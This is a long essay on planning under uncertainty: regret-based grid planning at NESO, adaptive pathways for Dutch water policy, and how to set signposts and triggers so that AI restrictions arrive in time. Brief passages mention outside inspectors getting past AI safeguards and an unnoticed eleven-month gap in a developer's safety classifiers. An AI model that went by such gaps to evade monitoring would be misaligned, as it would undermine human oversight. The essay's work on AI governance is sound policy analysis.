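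If the answer takes four years to arrive, waiting will have cost £120m in the scenario where the line is needed. Building straight away would have had a maximum regret of only £100m, in the scenario where the line isn't needed. The yearly calculation leads to the worse plan because it counts one year of delay at a time. Keeping forgone options in the benchmark would not correct this unless the planner also accounted for a possible four-year wait when deciding whether to start construction.

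An AI regulator that reviewed its policy every year could fall into the same pattern. It would readily pay for inspectors and tests, which are cheap, but put off an expensive restriction each year, believing that the next year's evidence would settle the matter.

The review still lists advantages of the method. Cheap early work keeps the earliest completion date available, and NESO can develop competing projects side by side until it knows more about them. Holding back on construction can also prevent an expensive line that nobody needs. But NESO may pay to design two projects and build only one, and companies get confusing signals when it approves a project and then stalls it.

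The review considered an alternative in which NESO would choose one sequence of projects that did well across all the scenarios, carry out its first step, and recalculate a year later. Such a sequence could make later projects depend on something observable, such as forecast congestion. This would be much closer to a staged strategy than the existing method, which can give little or no value to such flexibility because it designs each sequence for one scenario and assumes that planners will soon know which scenario they are in. According to the review, the main risk of the alternative is that NESO would build a network that looked best across all the scenarios beforehand but did not suit the one that occurred. NESO might also discard a promising project before anyone had studied it properly.

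### The case for the old method

The review's main argument for least worst regret is that probabilities would give too much power to whoever chose them. A company that ships gas would probably consider a low-carbon future less likely than an offshore wind developer would, even if both answered honestly. Changing a single probability could switch the recommendation to another project, and outsiders would struggle to detect abuse. NESO would also have to put odds on policies that ministers had not yet decided, which the review considers inappropriate.

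An outside assessment broadly supported the method. In *Study of advanced modelling for network planning under uncertainty*, Mancarella, Püschel-Løvengreen and colleagues (2020) surveyed how other countries plan their grids and found no system operator that appeared to attach probabilities to its scenarios. They judged the British approach among the most advanced, partly because it allows some flexibility over time, and thought it suitable for a planner that wants to avoid large risks.

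Mancarella and colleagues also argued, mistakenly, that the method implicitly gives every scenario an equal probability. Listing one scenario twice would double its weight in an equally weighted average but leave every maximum regret unchanged. Their proposed extension, least worst weighted regret, gives each scenario a weight that works much like Dominitz and Manski's degrees of membership. After a trial, NESO adopted it in 2021 as an aid for discussing borderline projects.

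Ofgem worried that one ambitious scenario, called Gone Green, could trigger unnecessary investment on its own. In response, the review proposed a committee to examine borderline recommendations and a check on the probabilities they imply. The check calculates how likely the scenario behind a recommendation would have to be for the recommended option to have the highest expected value. In the 2023 version of the example, if only scenarios A and C are considered, proceeding with both projects has the highest expected value when the probability of A is above about 16%. A committee that thought A much less likely than that would have reason to overrule the recommendation. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 16%.

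### Irrelevant options and repeated decisions

In February 2025, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) of the University of Edinburgh advised NESO to replace the method. In their note *CSNP*, named after the Centralised Strategic Network Plan that NESO is preparing, they call the method's objectivity illusory because the result depends heavily on which scenarios the analysts include. Analysts can only include or exclude each scenario, so they exercise as much judgement as they would in choosing probabilities, but less visibly.

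They also object that an option nobody would sensibly choose can change the result, as the all-out race did in the earlier AI example. They cite Anderson and Zachary's *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2023), which proves that one can generally make any option win by adding another with carefully selected costs, and conclude that interested parties could manipulate the method.

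The 2023 version of NESO's example shows how this could happen. Proceeding with both projects wins, with a maximum regret of £15m. A fifth option worth £190m in scenario C and nothing in A or B would have a maximum regret of £200m, so it would not be selected. But it would raise the benchmark in scenario C from £150m to £190m, which would increase the maximum regret of proceeding with both projects to £55m. Proceeding with only the first project would then win, because its maximum regret would stay at £51m.

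The companies that own the transmission lines propose many of the projects, so they have some influence over which options are compared. NESO's review had already recognised the problem and recommended including only projects that someone could deliver. It pointed out that an added option can change the result only if it is the best in at least one scenario, in which case it does show what the other choices would give up. This answer is reasonable when the added project is deliverable, but it makes the result depend on how well NESO can screen out projects that are not.

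Dent and colleagues also say it is difficult to see how weighted regret could extend to repeated decisions over long periods. A Bayesian planner can assign probabilities to possible futures and account for later choices when making the first one. The one-year assumption shows that the difficulty is real, but the step-by-step equation of Rigter and colleagues does calculate regret over many decisions, although exact answers are often infeasible to compute for large problems.

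### The proposed replacement

The Edinburgh team and the consultancy Frazer-Nash recommended *robust Bayesian analysis*. The planner gives each scenario a probability, finds the option with the lowest expected cost, and then repeats the calculation with many other sets of probabilities. An option is robust if it stays the best, or close to it, across all the plausible sets.

Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CSNP*, the project's main report, using data based on a past NESO assessment. The data covered five possible reinforcements, in 32 combinations, and four scenarios. Building all five was the least-worst-regret option, with a maximum regret of £1.5m. It also had the lowest expected cost in 99.4% of the sets of probabilities the team tried.

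They then added £10m, or 0.04%, to the cost of building all five in one scenario. The least worst regret choice changed to building only four. Those four also became the most common best choice under the Bayesian method, but for only 57% of the sets of probabilities, and building all five was still best for most of the rest. A planner using the Bayesian method would see that the decision was close and could look into which scenario it depended on.

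Least worst regret is less fragile than the 0.04% suggests, because the choice depends on the difference between the options, and £10m is more than six times the original maximum regret of £1.5m. That £10m altered the first choice under both methods. The main advantage of the Bayesian results is that they show how narrow the lead is, though NESO could learn something similar by publishing the runner-up's regrets. Palmer and colleagues describe the percentages as "confidence", but an option that is best in 57% of the sets does not have a 57% chance of being the right choice, because the figure depends on which sets the analysts try and how often they try each one.

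Dent and colleagues base their recommendation on a judgement about the grid. They accept that deep uncertainty may require other methods, but they think NESO's possible futures are well enough understood, and its choices clear enough, to use explicit probabilities. Few people could say the same of advanced AI, where forecasters disagree about both the probabilities and the models behind them. The case for replacing minimax regret is therefore stronger for the grid than for AI policy. The advice to try many sets of probabilities and see where the decision changes is useful in both.

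NESO had its own reasons for wanting to replace least worst regret. According to the project's web page, *CSNP Decision Making Tool*, the operator is moving from a range of scenarios to a single pathway for the near term. It also needs to build some lines before demand for them is certain, and it considers the rule too risk-averse for that.

The project's public record does not show that NESO has adopted the new method. A summary from the Energy Networks Association, an industry body, reports a recommendation and a strategy for implementing it, but no decision to implement it. The March 2025 methodology, issued a month after the recommendation, still used least worst regret for the interim network plan. Ofgem has since approved a separate methodology for the full plan (Ofgem, *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology*). That plan is due by December 2028 (Ofgem, 2026).

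Elsewhere in its work, NESO still uses least worst regret to recommend how much generating capacity Britain should secure in advance, according to the Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which reviews these recommendations for the government. Since 2025, NESO has added a risk premium to the result. The panel supports this as an ad hoc measure because the regret calculation now covers fewer scenarios.

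## How adaptive-pathways planning compares sequences of actions

NESO decides each year only what to do next, whereas planners who use adaptive pathways lay out whole sequences of actions at the start. A *pathway* is a sequence of policy actions in which each takes over when the previous one no longer meets its objectives. The approach developed in Dutch water management, where governments expect to act several times over a century but don't know when.

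In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, the best-known version, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined two earlier methods. In the first, adaptive policymaking, which they trace to Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001), the planner writes a basic plan, lists the ways it could fail, and prepares responses with signposts and triggers. This protects a plan but gives little help in choosing one or ordering its actions. The second method, adaptation pathways, maps many possible sequences of actions but gives no guidance on turning the map into a plan.

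### From objectives to a map

The planner first states the objectives as measurable targets, such as no more than one water shortage in ten years. The planner then builds scenarios that follow the main uncertainties year by year, and checks when the current policy would start to miss these targets.

For each possible new action, the planner then looks for its *tipping point*, the conditions under which the action stops meeting the objectives. A dike's tipping point might be one metre of sea level rise. The date when those conditions arrive depends on the scenario, and a rough estimate is enough. Haasnoot and colleagues give the example of a tipping point reached after 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

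The planner connects the actions in a diagram like a metro map. Each line is an action and ends at that action's tipping point, and a government can switch to another line before reaching it. In one invented example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D work for the next 100 years in every scenario, and Action C does in every scenario except one. Action B lasts only about five years, so a government that chose it would soon have to switch again.

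All the routes on the map meet the main objectives, but they differ in their costs and side effects, which the planner lists on a scorecard. Switching routes can be expensive, for example if a government has to tear out a new sluice to build a bigger one. Some first steps make a later switch so expensive that nobody would attempt it, or rule it out altogether. Planners call this lock-in. Before taking a step, the planner can use the map to see which later actions would become forgone options.

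The planner selects preferred pathways from the map, typically two to four, that suit people with different values. The planner then adds contingency actions to keep each pathway on course, along with signposts and triggers for starting them. The final plan lists what to do now, including actions that keep later ones available, and what to monitor. If its assumptions clearly stop holding, the planner reassesses the whole plan.

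### Fresh water in the Rhine delta

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They defined success as 100 years with no floods, no harm to nature, and water shortages at most about once in ten years. In their scenarios, the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the Dutch population went from 16 million to either 12 or 24 million.

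The team had no model fast enough to simulate whole pathways, so it estimated the tipping points from expert judgement and earlier model results. It also assumed that the climate and society would change at a steady rate.

| Action to secure fresh water | Meets the objectives until about | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use flexible lake levels | 2030–2040 | Minor |
| Send more Rhine water to the lake in droughts | 2040 | Minor |
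| Raise the lake by 0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | Minor |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Let the lake fall by 0.6 m in dry periods | 2060–2070 | Low |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Let the lake fall by 0.8 m and adapt infrastructure | 2100 | Moderate |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |
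| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | After 2100 | Low |

The current policy would be enough for about 30 years, and small improvements would add about ten more. Haasnoot and colleagues exclude routes that begin with a large action, because the country may never need it and could still take it later.

To protect against flooding as the sea rises, the government can either raise the lake too, so that excess water still drains into the sea by gravity, or install large pumps and keep the lake at its present level. Choosing pumps would create a lock-in by ruling out all three actions that raise the lake, including one of the few that would last beyond 2100.

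The team drew preferred pathways for three outlooks. People who trust government control would manage the lake's level. People who put the environment and equity first would adapt farming and land use to the water available. People who trust markets would rely on efficient water use and new crops. These pathways share some early stages, so all three groups could agree on a first step. For example, the government could start with more efficient water use, then raise the lake by 0.1 metres, and decide later whether to raise it further or change crops.

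In the resulting plan, the government introduces flexible lake levels and more efficient water use now. It does not need to raise the lake substantially before about 2080, but it restricts building around the lake to keep that option open. It also funds research into hardier crops and prepares to act when old sluices need maintenance anyway, or after a dry year has increased public support.

Haasnoot and colleagues describe this as a first tentative test with many simplifications. It shows how people who disagree about values can share a first step, but a single case on paper can't show that a government following the plan would do better than one that improvised.

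### A standard that stays put when options disappear

Haasnoot and colleagues do not discuss dynamic consistency, so the comparison with regret that follows is an inference from how their method works. Write v(f, s) for how well plan f performs in state s, and T for the standard it has to meet. Then:

f is acceptable if v(f, s) ≥ T for every state s

Regret depends on the best payoff on the menu, whereas this condition involves no plan except f. An acceptable plan therefore stays acceptable when another option is lost. It also stays acceptable when a state is ruled out, because there are then fewer states in which it could fail. Halpern and Leung's condition for avoiding preference reversals holds if we replace "best" with "acceptable".

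Hayashi's licensing example shows the difference. Licensing has a payoff of 2 whether the risk is low or high. Light rules yield 4 if the risk is low and 1 if it is high, while a moratorium yields −1 if the risk is low and 5 if it is high. Suppose the government sets a minimum payoff that an option must reach at both risk levels.

| Minimum payoff | Acceptable at the start | Acceptable after the moratorium lapses |
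|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | None | None |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Licensing | Licensing |
| Above −1, up to 1 | Licensing, light rules | Licensing, light rules |
| −1 or lower | All three | Licensing, light rules |

If the government requires an outcome of at least 2, it plans to license developers and still does so a year later. The developer in Hayashi's other example, who promises to pause after a warning, also keeps to its plan. If it accepts nothing worse than −7, its promised plan meets that minimum at the start. After a warning, pausing still meets the minimum, but continuing does not, because it could result in −16.

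This stability has a drawback. Light rules would yield twice as much as licensing if the risk proved low, but a fixed standard ignores this advantage, while minimax regret counts it. A planner who raises the standard until only one option can meet it ends up with Wald's maximin rule.

Several options may also meet the standard. With a minimum of 1, both licensing and light rules pass, so the government needs another criterion. If it uses minimax regret and keeps the moratorium in the benchmark at first, it will choose licensing and then switch to light rules a year later, as before. If it instead removes unacceptable options before calculating any regrets, the moratorium never sets a benchmark, and the government chooses light rules at the start and keeps them. This works only because the moratorium fails the standard. With a minimum of −1, all three options pass, and the government again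 switches from licensing to light rules.

Haasnoot and colleagues base this choice on the scorecard and the preferences of the people involved, and suggest cost–benefit or multi-criteria analysis as an extension. Pathways planning therefore narrows the set of plans among which a reversal can occur, but a planner who uses regret for the final choice still needs one of the remedies described earlier.

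### When the standard changes

A fixed standard keeps a plan stable only if no one revises the standard. New model results for the IJsselmeer showed that the original pathways were stricter than the team had intended, allowing a shortage only about once in 100 years. Under the intended target of once in ten years, the current policy might last about 50 years instead of 30, which would delay the first major decision by two decades.

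Here the team was correcting an estimate. But a government about to reach a tipping point could relax the standard simply to put off an expensive action. Haasnoot and colleagues expect some standards to change, since their signposts include how much flood and drought risk society accepts. They also report that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, in which case nobody can tell when an action has reached its tipping point.

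The earlier test for new information also works for a new standard, using the original map instead of the original table. If people really have come to accept more risk, a different pathway may be right, but the fact that an action is expensive and now due is not by itself a reason to abandon it.

Adaptive policymaking has a similar safeguard, because planners are supposed to reassess the whole plan only when its critical assumptions have clearly failed. Losing an option they knowingly gave up is not such a failure, and moving to the next action at a tipping point follows the existing plan.

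Not every pathways study has a standard of this kind. *Adaptation pathways*, a review of the field, found three groups of approaches, only one of which centres on performance thresholds. Another emphasises learning among the people affected, and the third emphasises long-term transformation. A later government has much more room to reinterpret a pathway that sets only a broad direction of change.

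### When regret defines failure

Robust Decision Making is a related method in which analysts test a strategy in thousands of simulated futures. They use a statistical search, called scenario discovery, to find the conditions its failures share. Then they improve the strategy and test it again. The analysts must decide what counts as a failure, and often define it by regret.

Helgeson describes a study that compared 24 strategies for water supply in southern California. The analysts took the strategy that looked best under official demand forecasts as their base case. They counted it as a failure in any future where another strategy beat it on cost by more than a set amount. Two sets of conditions accounted for 75% of the failures. In one, the region built too much supply, and in the other, rapid growth left it with too little.

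Helgeson points out that changing the list of strategies can change which futures count as failures under a definition like this. Suppose the strategy that beat the base case depends on a reservoir, and the site for the reservoir is then lost. The base case may now count as a success in the same future, even though it supplies no more water. If planners had based a trigger on the original failures, recalculating it from the remaining strategies could move or eliminate it. A trigger based on a fixed level of water reliability would not change.

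In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) compared the two methods by applying them to the same imaginary river, modelled on a stretch of the Rhine delta. They considered 20 actions, from higher dikes to floating houses, under futures that varied in climate, land use, dike strength and other factors. They measured casualties, flood damage and costs over 100 years.

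For Robust Decision Making, they first tested having no new policy and found that flood damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of 5,000 futures. Severe climate change combined with urban growth accounted for about nine in ten of these. After several rounds of testing, they settled on a plan to build dikes for a 1-in-500 flood, then raise them to withstand a 1-in-1,000 flood if a signpost indicated severe climate change. The signpost was the number of days with low river flow, averaged over 30 years.

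A computer searched 1,000 possible pathways, each a sequence of up to three actions with rules for when to move to the next. It looked for pathways that kept both the average and the spread of casualties, damage and costs low, and found 11 that no other pathway beat on every measure. One begins with dikes built for a 1-in-500 flood plus half a metre. These last 50 to 75 years, depending on the climate, after which the government can either strengthen the dikes or build floating homes. Other pathways begin by giving the river a little more room, which is enough for only a few years.

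Neither method was clearly better. None of the 11 pathways beat the Robust Decision Making plan on every measure, so that plan was good enough to belong with them. The pathways search covered far more sequences but needed 200,000 simulations, compared with 70,000 for Robust Decision Making. Robust Decision Making tested only 14 policies, and the analysts chose many of them in response to earlier results, so another team might have reached a different plan.

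The two sets of plans also differed in the timing of their actions. Scenario discovery showed which conditions led to failure, which gave the analysts a signpost that could prompt action before a flood. The rules in the pathways search triggered the next action only if a flood of a given severity had occurred in the previous five years. Rules like these would be useless for an AI danger whose first serious event was a catastrophe. Kwakkel and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by using scenario discovery to find signposts for pathways.

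The comparison cannot show whether regret makes plans less stable, because neither analysis used regret. The Robust Decision Making analysis set fixed limits on damage and casualties, and the pathways search scored each pathway by averages and spreads. Neither kind of measure depends on which other options are available. If one pathway became unavailable, the others would keep their scores, and none of the 11 would become worse than another on every measure.

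Even so, Kwakkel and colleagues changed one of the fixed limits in the second round of Robust Decision Making, cutting the damage limit from €50 billion to €10 billion. They hadn't started with the stricter limit mainly because it would have flagged too many futures for the software to sort into clear groups. The change is harmless in a study that commits nobody to anything, but in a real plan it would alter which futures required action, so officials would have to explain it.

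### Choosing the plan and carrying it out

Helgeson observes that many of these applied methods lack a recognisable decision rule, and argues that their main contribution is to structure the decision by helping planners create options and work out which differences between futures matter. On this view, a planner could use a pathways map to draw up a list of options and then use minimax regret to choose among them.

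Structuring a decision around a threshold has drawbacks. In an example based on Boston's water supply, the threshold is a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. Systems with a 90% chance and a 30% chance both fail, though most people would much prefer the first. Planners also usually start with the existing policy and look for conditions that make it fail, which may bias the analysis towards the futures that matter most for that policy.

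One reply to this charge of bias is that planners restructure the problem several times and so consider it from different perspectives. Helgeson notes that this fits poorly with decision theory's usual assumption that people settle on one description of a problem before evaluating the options. Restructuring is a particular difficulty for minimax regret because each new description may change the menu of options and the benchmarks used to measure regret.

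Political scientists raise a different objection, which concerns how plans are carried out. El-Taliawi and Goyal (2026), in *The Politics of Policy Robustness*, argue that the features meant to keep a policy flexible can make it rigid or open it to opportunism. Groups that benefit from one pathway may organise to defend it. Money and staff flow to the current approach, which makes the alternatives harder to adopt. Officials may play down a trigger to avoid a disruptive change. Scheduled reviews give opponents regular chances to replace the policy instead of adjusting it.

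El-Taliawi and Goyal analysed 312 publications on robust and adaptive policy to see how far researchers had considered such problems. Only one of the eight main themes they identified concerned governance. Just 15 publications used terms from any of four leading theories of policy change in their titles or abstracts, some in an unrelated sense. A search like this misses papers that discuss politics in other words or only in the main text. But the 312 publications also rarely cite the classic works on policy change, which suggests that they pay little attention to politics.

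El-Taliawi and Goyal derive the political effects mostly from general theories, so their review is better evidence of a gap in the research than of the effects themselves. If they are right, though, the fixed standard is an obvious target. An official who can't show that a planned action is wrong may still be able to argue, when the plan is reviewed, that the standard is too strict.

Experience with pathways is now extensive. According to PreventionWeb, a review led by Haasnoot mapped 355 studies and assessed 238 in detail, in fields such as coastal management, farming and urban drainage. New Zealand has used the method for ten years. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), which draws lessons from that decade, still describes concrete action ahead of climate impacts as "elusive", although it considers such planning key to closing the gap. Many plans have therefore not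 yet reached the most important test of dynamic consistency, whether a government takes an expensive later step when it is due.

### A small map for AI

Suppose a government adopts the standard that no company may release an AI system without good evidence that nobody can use it to kill large numbers of people. The following illustrative map has three actions.

| Action | Meets the standard as long as | Hands over when |
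|---|---|---|
| Developers test their systems and publish the results | Tests show that new systems can't give serious help with such an attack | Tests can no longer rule this out; licensing begins |
| Government licenses systems that have strong safeguards | Outside inspectors can't get past the safeguards | Inspectors get past them and developers can't repair them; a halt begins |
| Government halts the release of more capable systems | The halt covers every developer able to build one | A developer outside its reach is close to building one; the government reassesses the whole plan |

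The government would begin with published tests, but the map shows what else it has to do now. Licensing requires legal powers and trained inspectors, and each handover has to start early enough for the next action to be ready in time. A developer could also create a lock-in by publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because the government could then no longer withdraw the model or force users to keep its safeguards. A government that wants licensing to remain effective may therefore need rules on publishing weights while it is still relying on tests.

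The first handover depends on what the tests can rule out, so it would not move if another option, such as an international moratorium, became unavailable in the meantime.

A route that began with published tests would still fail the standard in a scenario where a single new system went from harmless to highly dangerous before licensing was ready. In the earlier example with fast danger, the worst payoff was 10 for the staged plan and 40 for immediate restriction. Only immediate restriction would pass if the government required at least 40 in every state, but both would pass if it required only 10.

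## Designing signposts and triggers that work in time

A government can follow a staged plan faithfully and still fail because the trigger comes too late. Whoever sets the trigger has to work backwards from the harm and allow for every delay along the way.

### The timing condition

Some time passes between a signpost reaching its trigger and anyone knowing about it. This *detection delay* includes the wait for the next round of tests and the time it takes to analyse the results. Officials then need time to decide, and the action needs its lead time before it takes effect. A trigger works in time only if:

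expected time from trigger to harm > detection delay + decision time + lead time

If the expected time is only slightly longer than the delays, this condition is met, but the action may still come too late almost half the time. A planner using minimax regret would check the condition in every state on the list, including the one where harm arrives soonest. In the earlier example of fast danger, no trigger meets the condition.

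Detection can be slow even inside a company that is looking for problems. According to ai.rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content.

### An example in months

METR measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, the length of software task they can complete about half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It doubled about five and a half times in 29 months, or roughly once every five months.

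Suppose the horizon doubles every six months, and that systems become dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. The danger level is invented for the example. If detection takes three months, the decision three and the restriction twelve, the total delay is 18 months, during which the horizon doubles three times. The trigger can therefore be no higher than 160 / 8 = 20 hours. In general:

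highest workable trigger = danger level / 2^(total delay / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Trigger with 18 months' delay | Trigger with 12 months' delay | Trigger with 6 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| 4 months | 7 hours | 20 hours | 57 hours |
| 3 months | 2.5 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours |

A trigger at one-eighth of the danger level will look premature to many people when it goes off, because the systems they can see will be far from dangerous. Yet even this trigger fails if progress speeds up. With a doubling time of three months, the horizon would grow from 20 hours to the danger level of 160 hours in nine months. The restriction would take effect nine months after that, when the horizon had reached 1,280 hours.

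Real measurements are also less smooth than the formula. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. A planner with an eight-hour trigger would have seen one reading well below it and the next well above. The 95% confidence interval for the second model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to tell such capable systems apart. At one doubling every six months, that interval covers about 22 months of progress, longer than the delay in the example.

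### False alarms and missed alarms

With measurements this noisy, a trigger can go off when nothing dangerous is happening (a false alarm) or fail to go off when it should (a missed alarm). Lowering the trigger's threshold reduces missed alarms but produces more false ones.

Suppose that in a test of dangerous abilities, harmless systems score 40 on average and dangerous systems score 60, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10. We can use this test as the signpost in the staged plan from the earlier example, which had a regret of 15 when the signpost was right, 55 after a false alarm and 75 after a missed alarm. Averaging over the test's errors in each state gives the following regrets.

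| Trigger score | False alarms | Missed alarms | Regret if benign | Regret if dangerous | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 31% | 7% | 27 | 19 | 27 |
| 49 | 18% | 14% | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| 50 | 16% | 16% | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| 55 | 7% | 31% | 18 | 34 | 34 |

The best trigger is about 49, slightly below the midpoint, because a missed alarm is worse than a false one. To find it, the planner needs the error rates but not the probability that AI is dangerous.

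A better test can reduce both errors. Averaging four independent tests would halve the standard deviation, and a trigger at 50 would then have about a 2% chance of each error and a maximum regret of about 16. But if the four tests ran one after another and each took three months, they would add nine months to the detection delay. In the time-horizon example with a six-month doubling time, the trigger would have to fall from 20 hours to about 7.

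Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, calculated such errors for a real structure, the Afsluitdijk. This 32-kilometre dam separates the IJsselmeer from the Wadden Sea. In their plan, the government decides around 2050 whether to raise the renovated dam, leave it alone, or remove part of it to make room for nature. It raises the dam if the annual risk of failure reaches 1 in 5,000, and chooses nature if the risk falls to 1 in 12,000. For each possible trigger value, they calculated:

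false-alarm rate = P( signpost ≥ trigger, given current conditions )

missed-alarm rate = P( signpost < trigger, given conditions at the tipping point )

The team first tried the average rate of sea level rise over ten years at den Oever, the nearest gauge. This signpost detected faster sea level rise with very little error but could hardly detect stronger storms, which also endanger the dam. The highest water level each year, averaged over twenty years, detected both. The combined expected costs of false and missed alarms were lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on whether sea level rise had sped up or storms had become stronger.

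The same signpost failed for the nature option because no trigger value kept both errors low. The difference between current conditions and a risk of 1 in 12,000 was too small to detect. Combining the gauge with four neighbouring ones helped considerably but still left a noticeable risk of error. The team also ignored possible correlation between the stations, even though a storm that hits one gauge is likely to hit the next. AI tests that share a flaw would give false confidence in the same way.

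If no trigger keeps both false and missed alarms at acceptable levels and no better signpost exists, Raso and colleagues recommend redesigning the plan to include fixed actions that don't depend on monitoring. For AI, this could mean imposing restrictions now. They add that choosing a signpost is mostly technical, but choosing a trigger is partly political because the two kinds of error harm different groups. Studies that look for climate change usually control only false alarms because they put the burden of proof on whoever asserts a change. An AI regulator who demands proof of danger before acting does the same, which is a poor choice when a missed alarm does at least as much harm as a false one.

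### Separating early signals from decisions

A planner can also use one trigger to start cheap preparations and another to start the expensive action. A 2018 study of flooding at six New Zealand coastal sites tested such a design. The harm to avoid was five floods in ten years, each of a size that now has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The decision trigger was five smaller floods in ten years, each of a size with a 5% annual chance today. The early signal was five even smaller floods in ten years, each of a size with an 18% annual chance today.

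| Stage | Typical start of the ten-year period | Confidence that it comes before the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early signal | 2030 | 80% |
| Decision trigger | 2043 | 50% |
| Harm | 2054 | |

The dates are medians across the sites and several scenarios for sea level rise. They appear to leave eleven years between the decision trigger and the harm, but officials have to wait for the five floods to happen, which could take until 2053 and use up nearly all of the warning. Also, 50% is a weak guarantee for a trigger meant to start a community's relocation. An earlier trigger would help, but it might go off decades before it was necessary.

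The definitions did not work well on other coasts. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, where tides dominate, the early signals were already occurring, and little time remained before the harm. The study therefore set different definitions for each type of coast. Similarly, a trigger that works for AI-assisted cyberattacks may be useless for biological weapons.

Counts of small floods can serve as a warning of large ones because the same rising sea causes both. Incident-reporting laws could supply similar counts of minor AI failures, but nobody has shown that minor failures become more frequent before a catastrophe.

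Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, examined how to choose signposts for the Dutch Delta Programme, which covers the Rhine. To find the latest time for a decision, they subtract the lead time of the next action from the time of each tipping point. A good signpost must give a signal before then. It must also be measurable, reliable, convincing to the people who have to act, and suited to the way their institutions make decisions.

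These criteria conflict. Flood damage convinces politicians, but floods are too rare and have too many causes to reveal a trend in time. For the Rhine, the team preferred the average flow in the summer half of the year to extreme flows. In a scenario where summer flows fall, winter peaks rise, so the summer average can also warn indirectly of floods. The team tested this with artificial weather records for a world 4°C warmer by 2100. The summer average gave a statistically significant signal around 2035–2045, and the yearly shortage of rain gave one around 2025–2035.

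How certain a signal must be depends on the action it will trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a signal strong if a trend this clear would appear by chance less than 5% of the time, moderate at 5–15%, and weak at 15–25%. A weak signal is enough to justify research and preparation. For a large investment they would normally want a strong signal, but would accept a weak one if the work takes 20 to 30 years and projections agree with the signal. They add that waiting for any signal is sometimes too risky.

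In the time-horizon example, suppose nine of the restriction's twelve months of lead time are inexpensive preparation, such as drafting rules and training inspectors. The government could start that work at 20 hours. Once it was done, only three months of lead time would remain, so the trigger for the restriction itself could rise from 20 hours to about 57. A false alarm at 20 hours would then waste only the preparation.

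### A benchmark that ran out in fourteen months

An AI signpost can quickly become useless. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the tier saturated.

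If a government had treated a score near the top as the danger level and faced the 18-month delay from the example, no trigger on the scale would have worked. Even a trigger at 5%, on the day the benchmark launched, would have been four months too late. A government that checked the score once a year could have seen it near the bottom at one review and near the top at the next.

The benchmark itself changed. In January 2026 Epoch AI found problems with two questions that had affected earlier scores, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June it corrected 12 questions and removed 7 of the original 48, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Such corrections improve a benchmark, but they can move a score across a trigger even though no system has changed. A plan that uses a benchmark needs a rule for handling corrections, such as retesting the earlier systems on the corrected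 version.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original Tier 4 problems with their solutions. This access does not seem to have inflated its score, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI withheld. Even so, a regulator whose trigger would restrict OpenAI should use questions that OpenAI has never seen.

Epoch AI already has a harder successor. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 math problems that were still open in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A regulator could switch to the new test, but the two scores show only that it is much harder than the old one. To move a trigger to the new test, someone has to work out which score on it corresponds to the same level of danger, preferably while both tests can still distinguish between systems.

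On this evidence, a rule based on how far the leading systems are from a test's top score is more useful than a fixed replacement date. A regulator could project from recent progress when those systems will reach the top, and begin replacing the test once that leaves too little time to build a new one and complete its planned response. Under this rule, work on a replacement for FrontierMath would have started at its launch.

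Frequently replacing tests also causes problems. Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, cite evidence that people who supply monitoring data grow tired and cynical when the requirements keep changing. Stable systems, however, can turn into routines that no longer teach anyone anything. Replacement also lets a government that wants to avoid an expensive step choose an easier test. One safeguard is to keep the danger level fixed and change only how it is measured. Another is to treat a saturated test as having set off its trigger until a new test shows otherwise.

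### Data that only the company holds

A more direct signpost for AI policy is how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

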